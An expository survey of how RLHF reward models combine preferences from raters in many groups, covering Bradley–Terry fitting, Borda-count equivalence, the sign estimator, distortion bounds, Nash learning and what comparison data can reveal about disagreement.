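# Combining human feedback for AI when raters belong to many groups with different preferences

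## How human feedback is combined, and what changes when raters divide into groups

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which answer is better. Chatbot developers use it for qualities such as tact or sensible caution, which are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognize when comparing two answers. OpenAI set the standard procedure in 2022 with InstructGPT, a language model that followed instructions, and RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT later that year. It is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

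Raters, the people who judge a model's answers, often disagree, but the standard method needs one score for each answer, so it has to combine their opinions. This does little harm when raters differ only because they are careless or undecided. It is more of a problem when they belong to groups that want different things, especially if some of the groups are small. Pollsters face a similar problem with divided electorates, and their tools for it include weighting respondents and modeling small subgroups. Whether those tools suit AI training depends on how the opinions are combined and for what purpose.

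### From one rater to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

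The resulting record contains the question, the winning answer and the losing answer. It usually omits the strength of the preference, so a rater who slightly preferred one answer and a rater who found the other answer insulting produce the same record. PRISM's raters score several answers at once, and researchers turn the scores into pairs. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) counted any gap between two scores as a win, however small. Some early projects asked raters for the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey.

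The records then train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with a part that gives out a single number, the score of an answer to a given question. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

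Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the lead, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose a rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, but the reward model at first scores the Zuma answer half a point higher. The model then gives the rater's choice a probability of 38 percent, and the penalty is 0.97. If training reverses the gap, the probability rises to 62 percent and the penalty falls to 0.47. Training seeks the scores that minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset.

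Most of the merging happens in that average. Some projects first have several people judge the same pair and take a majority vote, but this isn't necessary. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The lead is the same whether 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are undecided and would each pick A six times in ten. The formula doesn't include who the rater was. Raters who supply more comparisons also have more influence, unless the developer corrects for that.

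In the last stage, the language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift toward odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. An answer's score is then how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model. DPO puts this score into the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it merges raters in much the same way.

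The rater may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was correct, because it was fuller, or because it included a note of caution, but the record does not include the reason. The trained model may therefore become a little more cautious with everyone, including people who would have preferred just the correct name.

### Rater pools, target populations and preference groups

The rater pool consists of the people whose judgments a developer collected. The target population is everyone whose preferences the system is meant to reflect, such as all adults in the United States. Sana and colleagues describe the typical pool as a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, which gives some groups too much influence over training and others too little.

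The two can differ greatly. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that InstructGPT drew on about 40 raters, most of them English-speaking. Many preference judgments still come from very small pools, sometimes from inside the developer's own organization, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Large pools can be unbalanced too. The same review describes a volunteer effort with more than 13,000 contributors in 35 languages, in which English made up half of the data and German another fifth. Replacing raters with an AI judge, which is now common, does not help much, because the choices then depend on the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. The mix of human and AI feedback used in the leading models is not public, though Lambert reports that the laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

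A demographic group shares traits such as age, sex or schooling, while members of a preference group tend to rank the same answers in the same order, whatever their traits. The two kinds of group may overlap heavily on some questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, and hardly at all on others, such as whether it should get to the point faster. If impatient readers are equally common at every age, a pool of raters with exactly the right mix of ages can still contain far too many of them. Paid raters who compare answers all day might well be such a pool. The distinction matters for polling methods because a census counts people by demographic group, and there is no census of preference groups.

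*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded judgments, especially on complex questions of value, express no real preference, and that developers should establish what a judgment measures before they combine it with others. A 60 to 40 split might come from two groups with settled views, or from people who had no view until they were asked. Only the first case involves persistent disagreement, meaning disagreement that comes from stable differences between people, and only then can combining the judgments treat someone unfairly by overriding their preference.

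### Measuring fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of a population into more, and smaller, preference groups. Political scientists have a standard index for the same thing in party systems, the effective number of parties, which goes back to Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *The "Effective" Number of Parties*. Applied to preference groups, with p₁, p₂ and so on for each group's share of the population, it is

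N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

When the groups are equal in size, N is the number of groups. When they are unequal, N is lower. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains that a value of 4.14 means the system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size. It also warns against treating the index as a count, since a value of 3.00 can come from three parties, or from some arrangement of eight or 23.

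The index has a serious weakness for this purpose. Because it squares each group's share, it changes little when a small group divides. In a population that splits 60/25/15, the squares add up to 0.445, so N is 2.25. If the smallest group breaks into three groups of 5 percent that want different things, each adds only 0.0025 to the sum, compared with 0.36 for the majority. The sum falls to 0.43, and N rises only to 2.33. N cannot pass 2.37 however finely that last 15 percent divides, whereas splitting the majority into two groups of 30 percent would raise it to 3.77.

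The split raises the effective number only from 2.25 to 2.33, but it makes the small groups' preferences much harder to estimate. A random pool of 200 raters would include about 30 people from the group of 15 percent before the split, and only about ten from each of the groups that replace it. The effective number is a fair summary of how far large blocs dominate a population, but it reveals very little about small groups. Assessing those requires the shares themselves and the number of raters from the smallest group.

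Ballots list the parties in an election, and the results record each party's share, but a researcher has to infer raters' preference groups from their comparisons or from a survey. The number and sizes of these groups can also change with the question, so any value of N for a set of raters is an estimate.

### What the raters are for

An estimate can only be wrong relative to some target, and in RLHF the target is often unstated. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study, distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and values. Or they may have authority, meaning that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of whom they represent, whether or not the verdict is correct.

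Suppose 60 percent of a population wants a chatbot to decline a certain kind of joke, 40 percent wants it to tell such jokes, and the designers agree with the 40 percent. If 60 percent of raters choose "decline", whether their feedback is right depends on their role. If they are there to extend the designers' judgment, the feedback has failed. If they are there as evidence of the community's view, it is accurate, and the 60 percent figure should be preserved. If they hold authority, someone still has to choose a rule for turning that figure into a decision. More data cannot determine which of these interpretations of the raters' role is correct.

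The roles also differ in whether the pool must resemble the population.

When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, they don't need to represent anyone else. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and chose raters partly for agreeing with them at least 75 percent of the time. Coyne therefore thinks it is a mistake to criticize such a pool as unrepresentative. One can still object to giving raters this role, and Coyne says that it risks elitism and paternalism by leaving decisions to a handful of people.

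When raters give evidence about facts, their knowledge matters most. For a question about the dosage of a medicine, a pool of pharmacists is better than a cross-section of the public. Diversity can still matter, because people can often foresee how an answer might harm them better than outsiders can. But a group does not need raters in proportion to its size for this, and a few who can foresee such harms may be enough.

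When raters give evidence about a community's views, representativeness matters because the aim, as in a poll, is to measure how opinion is distributed across the community. An unrepresentative pool gives a wrong measurement, and the obvious remedy is to sample groups in proportion to their size or correct the sample afterwards. Coyne allows that some individuals might be unusually good at sensing what others think, but treats a representative pool as the default.

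When raters hold authority, representativeness matters for a different reason, because their right to decide for others depends on it. Nobody elected them, so that right rests only on their being a random or representative selection of the public, a kind of "mini-legislature", and on the developer's agreement to respect their decisions. Coyne argues that people who work for a developer can still have authority over it, since governments set up independent agencies with this kind of standing, though he concedes that developers seldom agree to this explicitly. Authority may also require more than proportional representation, since many people think a small minority should have some influence even when it is too small to get any that way.

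Polling methods therefore work better for estimating what a community thinks than for cases where raters have authority. In those cases, they can show that the panel resembles the public, but a better estimate can't settle whether to use majority rule or give minorities some protection, because that is a question of fairness.

Developers run into trouble when they confuse the roles raters play. Discarding raters who disagree with the majority makes sense when everyone is trying to reproduce the designers' view, because disagreement is then mostly error. But when the aim is to learn what a divided community thinks, it removes people whose views the developers need. Coyne attributes what he calls majoritarian collapse, the failure to take minority preferences into account where ethics requires it, partly to this mistake. His explanation is plausible, but he bases it on how developers describe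 and justify their methods, and he leaves open how many of RLHF's problems this confusion causes.

### How fragmentation could do harm

Once the target is a population with many preference groups, fragmentation could do harm in six ways.

- If the pool has a different mix of groups from the population, training aims at the wrong average, and recruiting more raters of the same kind does not move it.
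- Comparisons without enough information about who made them may leave groups unidentifiable, because two opposed camps can produce the same totals as one undecided crowd.
- As groups multiply, some cells (a cell is one combination of traits, such as women over 55 without a degree) end up with three or four raters, or none.
- Weights that make up for such gaps can let a few people stand in for thousands, and the result then swings with who those few happen to be.
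- Even in a perfectly representative pool, majority rule can outvote the same minority on question after question.
- A standard reward model gives each answer a number with no margin of error, so a score that rests on four raters looks just as firm as one that rests on four thousand.

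## Mathematical results: what one reward model learns from a divided population

The standard reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when the raters match the target population exactly and provide unlimited honest comparisons. Most of the mathematical work on this subject defines the right order by average utility, meaning how much each person gains or loses from an answer, averaged over everyone. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) defends this measure with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both meet certain conditions of rational choice, and society treats everyone alike, then social preferences must follow the sum of individual utilities. Average utility is a natural target when raters serve, in Coyne's terms, as evidence of what a community values. It is more doubtful when they hold authority, because a majority's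 verdict might then bind the developer even if the other answer has higher average utility.

### A small gain for many, a large loss for a few

Aouad and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups and one contested answer. Everyone values the alternative, perhaps a polite refusal, at zero. Seventy percent of people gain 1 from the contested answer, and the other 30 percent lose some larger amount, say 10. The contested answer's average utility is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the refusal is better on average.

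Now let each person choose between the two by the Bradley–Terry model, using their own utilities. Someone in the majority picks the contested answer 73.1 percent of the time, and someone in the minority picks it about once in 22,000 tries. Across the population, the contested answer's share of wins is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 0.512

To reproduce the 51.2 percent, the reward model must score the answer ln(0.512/0.488), or about 0.05, above the refusal. Because this difference is positive, reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward an answer that does harm on average. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because 51.2 percent is the true figure.

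Changing the size of the minority's loss shows where the information disappears.

| Loss to each member of the 30 percent | Average utility | Share of comparisons won | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

When everyone's stakes are modest, the learned score is close to the average. As the minority's loss grows from 3 to 100, the average falls by 29 points, but the score falls by only about 0.06. The score changes so little because people who lose 3 already reject the answer 95 percent of the time, so a larger loss can raise their rejection rate by at most 5 percentage points.

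In the example, 70 percent of people do prefer the contested answer and would approve it in a referendum, so the result is an error only for someone who thinks large losses should count for more than small gains. Also, "losing 10" in a Bradley–Terry model means rejecting the answer with near-perfect consistency. A rater may be that consistent because the answer would hurt them badly, or because it contains an obvious spelling mistake. Aouad and colleagues describe such raters as either caring most or having the best-informed opinions. The example therefore describes neglected harm only if consistency is a fair guide to what people have at stake.

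### The reward model as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the standard method turns out to follow an old voting rule. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen competitor:

Borda(y) = average, over competitors y′, of the probability that a random person prefers y to y′

A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in their Borda order, meaning by average win rate, if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof. Training stops improving the scores when the model's predicted average win rate for every answer equals the actual one. If an answer won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means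 a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual win rates. The survey traces the result through several rediscoveries to Anderson and colleagues in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF.

Because of this equivalence, RLHF can favor an answer other than the majority's first choice, contrary to the common impression that it follows the majority. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and that everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats both B and C with 60 percent of the votes, and B beats C unanimously. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B wins 70 percent and C wins 20 percent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives.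 Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over strong support, and note the usual complaint that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which answers are compared. If C makes up only a tenth of the answers that the developer draws, and A and B each make up 45 percent, B is rarely compared with C, which it beats easily. B then wins only about 51 percent of its comparisons with other answers, and A comes first. If the developer adds several paraphrases of C to the data, B returns to first place, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. This could easily happen in practice, because language models often produce near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that giving less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the data can prevent this, but someone first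 has to decide when two answers count as similar.

Even a step that looks like routine data cleaning can change which answer wins. Some projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two such contests and B wins one, so the 60 percent get their first choice instead of the compromise.

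Real reward models are also constrained because they compute every score from one set of parameters and can't adjust each answer's score separately. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model can therefore violate even a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to polynomial models of any fixed degree and to small neural networks. In its polynomial example, voters split two-thirds to one-third on every pair except one, on which they all agree, and the model ranks that pair backwards. The many disputed comparisons largely determine the parameters, because fitting them well improves the training objective more than fitting the one close comparison on which everyone agrees. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that linear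 models do respect unanimity under idealized conditions, with comparisons spread evenly in every direction.

### Why strong preferences have limited influence

Besides the Borda result on how answers rank, Aouad and colleagues worked out how much each person contributes to the fitted scores. They describe every answer by a list of features, such as length or caution, and every person by a list of weights on those features. A person's utility from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. If a developer wants the reward model to measure average utility, its weight on each feature should be the average of everyone's weights on that feature.

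Their Proposition 1 covers the case in which feature differences between paired answers follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Write θ for one person's weights and p for the probability that this person picks the first answer of a pair. The standard method then learns weights proportional to

average over people of v(θ) × θ, where v(θ) = average over pairs of p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a choice. It is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to choose either of two answers, and about 0.01 for someone who chooses one of them 99 percent of the time. People whose choices vary more therefore receive a larger multiplier than people with firm preferences.

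The effect is strong, but less extreme than Aouad and colleagues suggest when they write that the most decisive people are ignored in the limit. Under their Gaussian assumption, the multiplier shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so the two nearly cancel. With standardized features, someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's has a little under twice the influence, whereas a true average would give them ten times as much. At a hundred times the strength, they still have a little under twice the influence. In the two-group case, the minority lowers the score from 1 to 0.05, but stronger minority preferences would not lower it further.

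### The sign estimator and its symmetry assumption

Aouad and colleagues propose a replacement, the sign estimator, which changes only the training objective. The standard objective fits the model to how often each answer wins, while the sign estimator fits it only to which answer in each pair wins more often. Every comparison the model gets wrong carries the same penalty, so lopsided pairs no longer dominate the fit.

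A single reward model recovers the order of average utilities if people's preferences are symmetric around the average. For any two answers, let t be the average of the first answer's utility minus the second's, and let d be a particular person's deviation from that average. Symmetry means that deviations of +d and −d are equally common. The first answer's share of wins is the average of σ(t + d) over everyone, where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

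1. When t is zero, each person at +d has a counterpart at −d. Their probabilities of choosing the answer add up to 1, so the overall share of wins is exactly one half.
2. The share rises whenever t rises. It is therefore above one half when the average gap is positive, and below one half when it is negative.

Without the symmetry assumption, the share of wins still rises with the average, but it can cross one half in the wrong place. The assumption holds in the Gaussian mixed logit, a standard economic model of varied tastes, and Aouad and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can still be biased when it holds. The sign estimator therefore improves on ordinary RLHF for populations of this kind. However, its proven error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many.

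A small, intense minority breaks the symmetry. In the two-group case, the contested answer's average utility is −2.3, with the majority's utility 3.3 above that and the minority's 7.7 below. If both groups kept those deviations but the average rose to zero, the answer would win 67.5 percent of comparisons instead of 50. It would keep its lead until its average utility fell to about −2.4. At −2.3 it still wins 51.2 percent, so the sign estimator ranks it first and makes the same mistake as standard RLHF. The two methods always rank a single pair of answers the same way, since both put the more frequent winner first. The sign estimator's advantage comes from fitting one set of weights to many pairs.

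The main test so far of how much real preferences depart from symmetry is a simulation. Aouad and colleagues took 200 "digital twins", profiles built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another. The responses came from 43,834 items in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. The researchers estimated each twin's weights from the predicted probabilities, which gave them a known average for comparison. They then trained reward models on sampled choices and measured the angle between the learned weights and the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation.

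The standard method was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The learned order contradicted the true average on about 12 percent of pairs with the standard method and about 8 percent with the sign estimator. The researchers had not forced the twins to be symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But the twins were also fairly alike. On a typical pair, their probabilities of choosing a given answer differed by only about 10 percentage points, and a language model may well smooth away the unusual, intense preferences that would do the most damage. The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at ICML in 2026 adds tests on real human feedback, where the sign estimator predicted preferences better than the standard method. Those tests cannot check average utility directly, because nobody knows the true utilities of real raters.

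### How much average utility comparisons can hide

If the sign estimator can fail, perhaps a cleverer method would not. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that some loss is unavoidable for every method that gets one comparison per person. They measure the loss by distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

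Distortion is a worst-case ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. To make the ratio meaningful, every utility is set between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. A person picks x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's utility. If people pick their worst possible answer over their best possible answer 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

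No method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 4.6 this is 2.34. The reason is that the logistic curve is steep near zero and flatter further out, so a slight preference shifts a person's choices more per unit of utility than a strong one does. The same total utility therefore affects the comparisons more when many people each have a little of it than when a few people have a lot.

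Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population for which no method can reliably find the best answer from comparisons. Suppose β = 4.6 and 5 percent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 95 percent get nothing from the special answer and 0.0225 from each of the others. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the small group almost always chooses the special answer and the large group slightly favors the ordinary one, so each wins half the time. Two ordinary answers also split evenly, so the data don't show which answer is special, and with many answers a guess will almost always be wrong. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.05 and the others about 0.021, a ratio of 2.34.

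Adding more raters would only confirm the 50 percent. Asking each rater for a second comparison could help in principle, because it shows which choices the same person makes together. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound still applies to every rule that gives little weight to an answer that loses to all others. Both RLHF and its main alternative in this literature are such rules.

β has a paradoxical role in the formula. One might expect more reliable choices to make the problem easier, but the guarantee gets worse as β rises. A person who always picks the better answer reveals which one it is and nothing about how much better. Some inconsistency is useful, because people waver more when they have less at stake.

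### Nash learning and the three-group cycle

Nash learning from human feedback is a rival method that doesn't score answers. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then set two language models against each other in a game where the preferred answer wins. They aim for an equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half the time.

The difference from a reward model is clearest when group preferences form a cycle. Take three groups of equal size.

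| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Groups one and three prefer A to B, groups one and two prefer B to C, and groups two and three prefer C to A. Each majority is two-thirds of the population. Every person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can represent that cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

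When all pairs are compared equally often, a reward model gives the three answers the same score, since each wins one comparison by two to one and loses another by two to one. It therefore predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, even though raters favor one answer two to one in each. A slight accidental imbalance in the data would give one answer a higher score, and strong enough optimization would make that answer the model's standard reply.

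In the Nash game, a player who always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to an opponent who always answers C. Always answering B or C can be beaten in the same way. The only strategy that no opponent can beat on average is to give each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent who always answers C, this strategy ties when it draws C, wins two-thirds of the time when it draws B, and loses two-thirds of the time when it draws A, so it breaks even overall. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, call such a strategy a maximal lottery. Everyone in the example gets their favorite answer a third of the time.

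If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. The lottery therefore does not give groups proportional representation, and a rule that protects minorities needs a further principle. In the earlier example with groups of 60 and 40 percent, Nash learning without a limit on drift always returns A, the last choice of the 40 percent. In the two-group case, it also chooses the contested answer, because that answer has a 51.2 percent win rate.

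### What the bounds say about RLHF

Nash learning has the best possible distortion guarantee. Its policy wins at least half the time on average against every alternative, including the policy with the highest average utility, so the ratio of that policy's average utility to its own is at most the bound above. RLHF ranks answers by how often they beat other answers, and the bend in the curve can skew the scores of both the answer it picks and the answer it should have picked. Gölz and colleagues' upper bound for RLHF is therefore the square of the one for Nash learning, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6.

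These figures assume no limit on how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Actual training limits this drift, and the limit affects the two methods very differently. The table shows how the worst case grows for large β.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
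| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case requires an unusual combination of circumstances. Nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that most people love, but the starting model hardly ever produces C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to. It effectively has to choose between A, which most people like slightly, and B, which only a tiny minority likes. RLHF scores A and B almost entirely by how they do against C. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's firm votes give B a slightly better record, so RLHF picks B. If the developer also chooses the pairs in a correlated way, the loss has no upper limit.

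*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this explosion to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model produces. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, RLHF with a cap on extreme scores has distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. When they differ, distortion grows with the mismatch, but only moderately unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ. That seems the right reading of the current theory, which also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on their own model's answers. PRISM's mix of answers from many models is likely to be a poor match for any one of them.

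A method with the best possible guarantee can still perform poorly. On the 0-to-1 scale, the two-group case has β = 10. The majority values the contested answer at 0.1 and the refusal at 0, while the minority values the refusal at 1 and the contested answer at 0. Average utility is 0.07 for the contested answer and 0.30 for the refusal, so a method that chooses the contested answer has a distortion of 4.3. The optimal guarantee at that β is 5.0, so Nash learning does almost as badly here as its guarantee permits, and a developer could not detect this from the comparisons.

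### Whether more groups mean a larger loss

All these results concern differences among people, but they do not prove that the loss rises with the number of groups. Gölz and colleagues' bound depends on β, not on the number of groups, and two groups are enough to reach it. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities depend on a fixed set of features, and its bounds depend on the number of features. Shirali and colleagues found that pooled RLHF departs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that reflects how widely preferences vary, as summarized in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026).

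Whether the more popular answer is also better on average depends on how the groups' utilities are spread, not just on how many groups there are. If the 30 percent in the two-group case are split into three groups of 10 percent that lose 5, 10 and 15, the effective number of groups rises from 1.72 to 1.92. Average utility is still −2.3, the contested answer still wins 51.2 percent of comparisons, and the learned score is still about 0.05. Even with a hundred groups, the more popular answer in every pair would also be the better one on average if the groups were symmetric around the average.

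The digital-twin simulation gives a similar result. Aouad and colleagues exaggerated each twin's deviation from the average while keeping the number of twins at 200. Raising the variance of preferences twelvefold, which makes the typical deviation about three and a half times as large, increased the standard method's rate of wrong orderings from 11.6 to 18.2 percent and the sign estimator's from 8.2 to 11.2 percent. Nobody in this literature seems to have done the reverse, keeping the spread of preferences fixed while increasing the number of groups.

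The number of groups matters more directly when a developer models them separately. In the same simulation, Aouad and colleagues sorted raters into clusters and fitted a reward model to each. Two clusters did better than a single model, but performance got worse with three and five, possibly because each cluster had less data to learn from.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) comes closest to a theorem about raters who belong to many groups. Its method lets a language model give users different answers depending on their groups. The groups may overlap, so one person can count as young, rural and religious. With enough data, every group at once gets the optimal distortion guarantee, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number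 of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

Fragmentation greatly increases the number of raters needed because that number is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. A group of 1 percent needs ten times as many raters in the overall pool as a group of 10 percent. When groups don't overlap, adding more of them shrinks the smallest share, so moving from ten equal groups to a thousand multiplies the data requirement by more than a hundred. Overlapping groups can be numerous without being small, and in that case the requirement grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups.

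Splitting a group whose members disagree into two whose members mostly agree can reduce the loss, provided that both remain large enough to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the loss within a group is at most proportional to the utility its members give up by sharing one policy instead of each getting their favorite answer. If nearly all members have the same favorite, and the limit on drift allows the model to give it, distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone.

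The method works only if the groups are known in advance and their members can be identified from information such as account settings. Brodkey and colleagues show that if this information is unrelated to what people want, the method does not improve the worst case. A preference group that shares no visible trait would gain nothing from having its own policy, because there would be no way to tell who should receive it.

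## Mathematical results: what comparisons can reveal about disagreement

Most theorems about divided populations take the groups as given. But a developer usually has only a file of questions, each with a winning and a losing answer, and no record of who chose what. Without further assumptions, such a file cannot show whether groups exist. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this and works out what extra data would reveal whether they do.

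### Three explanations for a 50–50 split

Their model concerns one pair of answers, A and B, and doesn't rely on utilities or the Bradley–Terry formula. Each rater has fixed chances of preferring A, preferring B, or having no strict preference. Score these responses +1, −1 and 0, and call a rater's average score their lean, m. Someone who prefers A nine times in ten and B the other time has a lean of 0.8. Three quantities then describe the population:

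- The average direction, μ, is the mean of everyone's lean.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans. It is 0 when all raters have the same lean, and 1 when half always want A and half always want B.
- The third quantity, α, is the share of responses with no strict preference.

A standard interface makes raters choose, and in the model, those without a preference pick either option with equal probability. The share of raters choosing A is then (1 + μ)/2, regardless of τ and α. A 50–50 split is therefore consistent with three very different populations.

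| Population | Persistent disagreement | No strict preference | Choices of A | Raters who change their answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A developer might average out the raters' inconsistency in the first case, give the two groups different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

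Uneven splits are ambiguous too. Saravanan and colleagues show that the data allow every combination in which α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². When 60 percent choose A, persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.96. It could be that 60 percent firmly want A and 40 percent firmly want B, or that 20 percent firmly want A and everyone else picks at random with even odds. The range narrows as the split becomes more lopsided, but small groups remain hard to detect. If 5 percent of choices go to B, they may come from a firm minority of 5 percent, or from a population in which everyone picks B one time in twenty.

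### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Anonymous choices about one pair are a string of As and Bs, and each choice has the same probability of being an A. If two populations have the same μ, any given string is as likely in one as in the other. So a test that reports "two camps" 30 percent of the time when the camps exist will also report them 30 percent of the time in a population with the same μ and no camps. The test's rates of missed camps and false alarms add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more, however long the string is. Adding more questions does not help, because the model allows any combination of the three quantities on each question.

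A developer can learn more about disagreement by assuming more about individual raters. In a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate comparisons equals the chance of the reverse loop. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters need not fit a single Bradley–Terry model. For example, if three equal groups produce majorities that form a cycle, with each answer beating the next by two to one, the loop has a probability of 8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other. Anonymous data can therefore give evidence of groups, but only if every individual follows the Bradley–Terry model.

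However, passing the test does not show that raters agree. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair of answers splits 50–50, so a single Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits the data perfectly.

### Asking the same rater twice

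Repeated questions reveal persistent disagreement. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Two choices differ when their product is −1, so

chance that two choices differ = (1 − average product) / 2

1. For two randomly chosen raters, the average product is μ × μ, so they differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2.
2. For one rater asked twice, the average product is that rater's lean squared, m². Averaged over all raters, this is μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. One rater's two choices therefore differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.
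3. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves τ/2.

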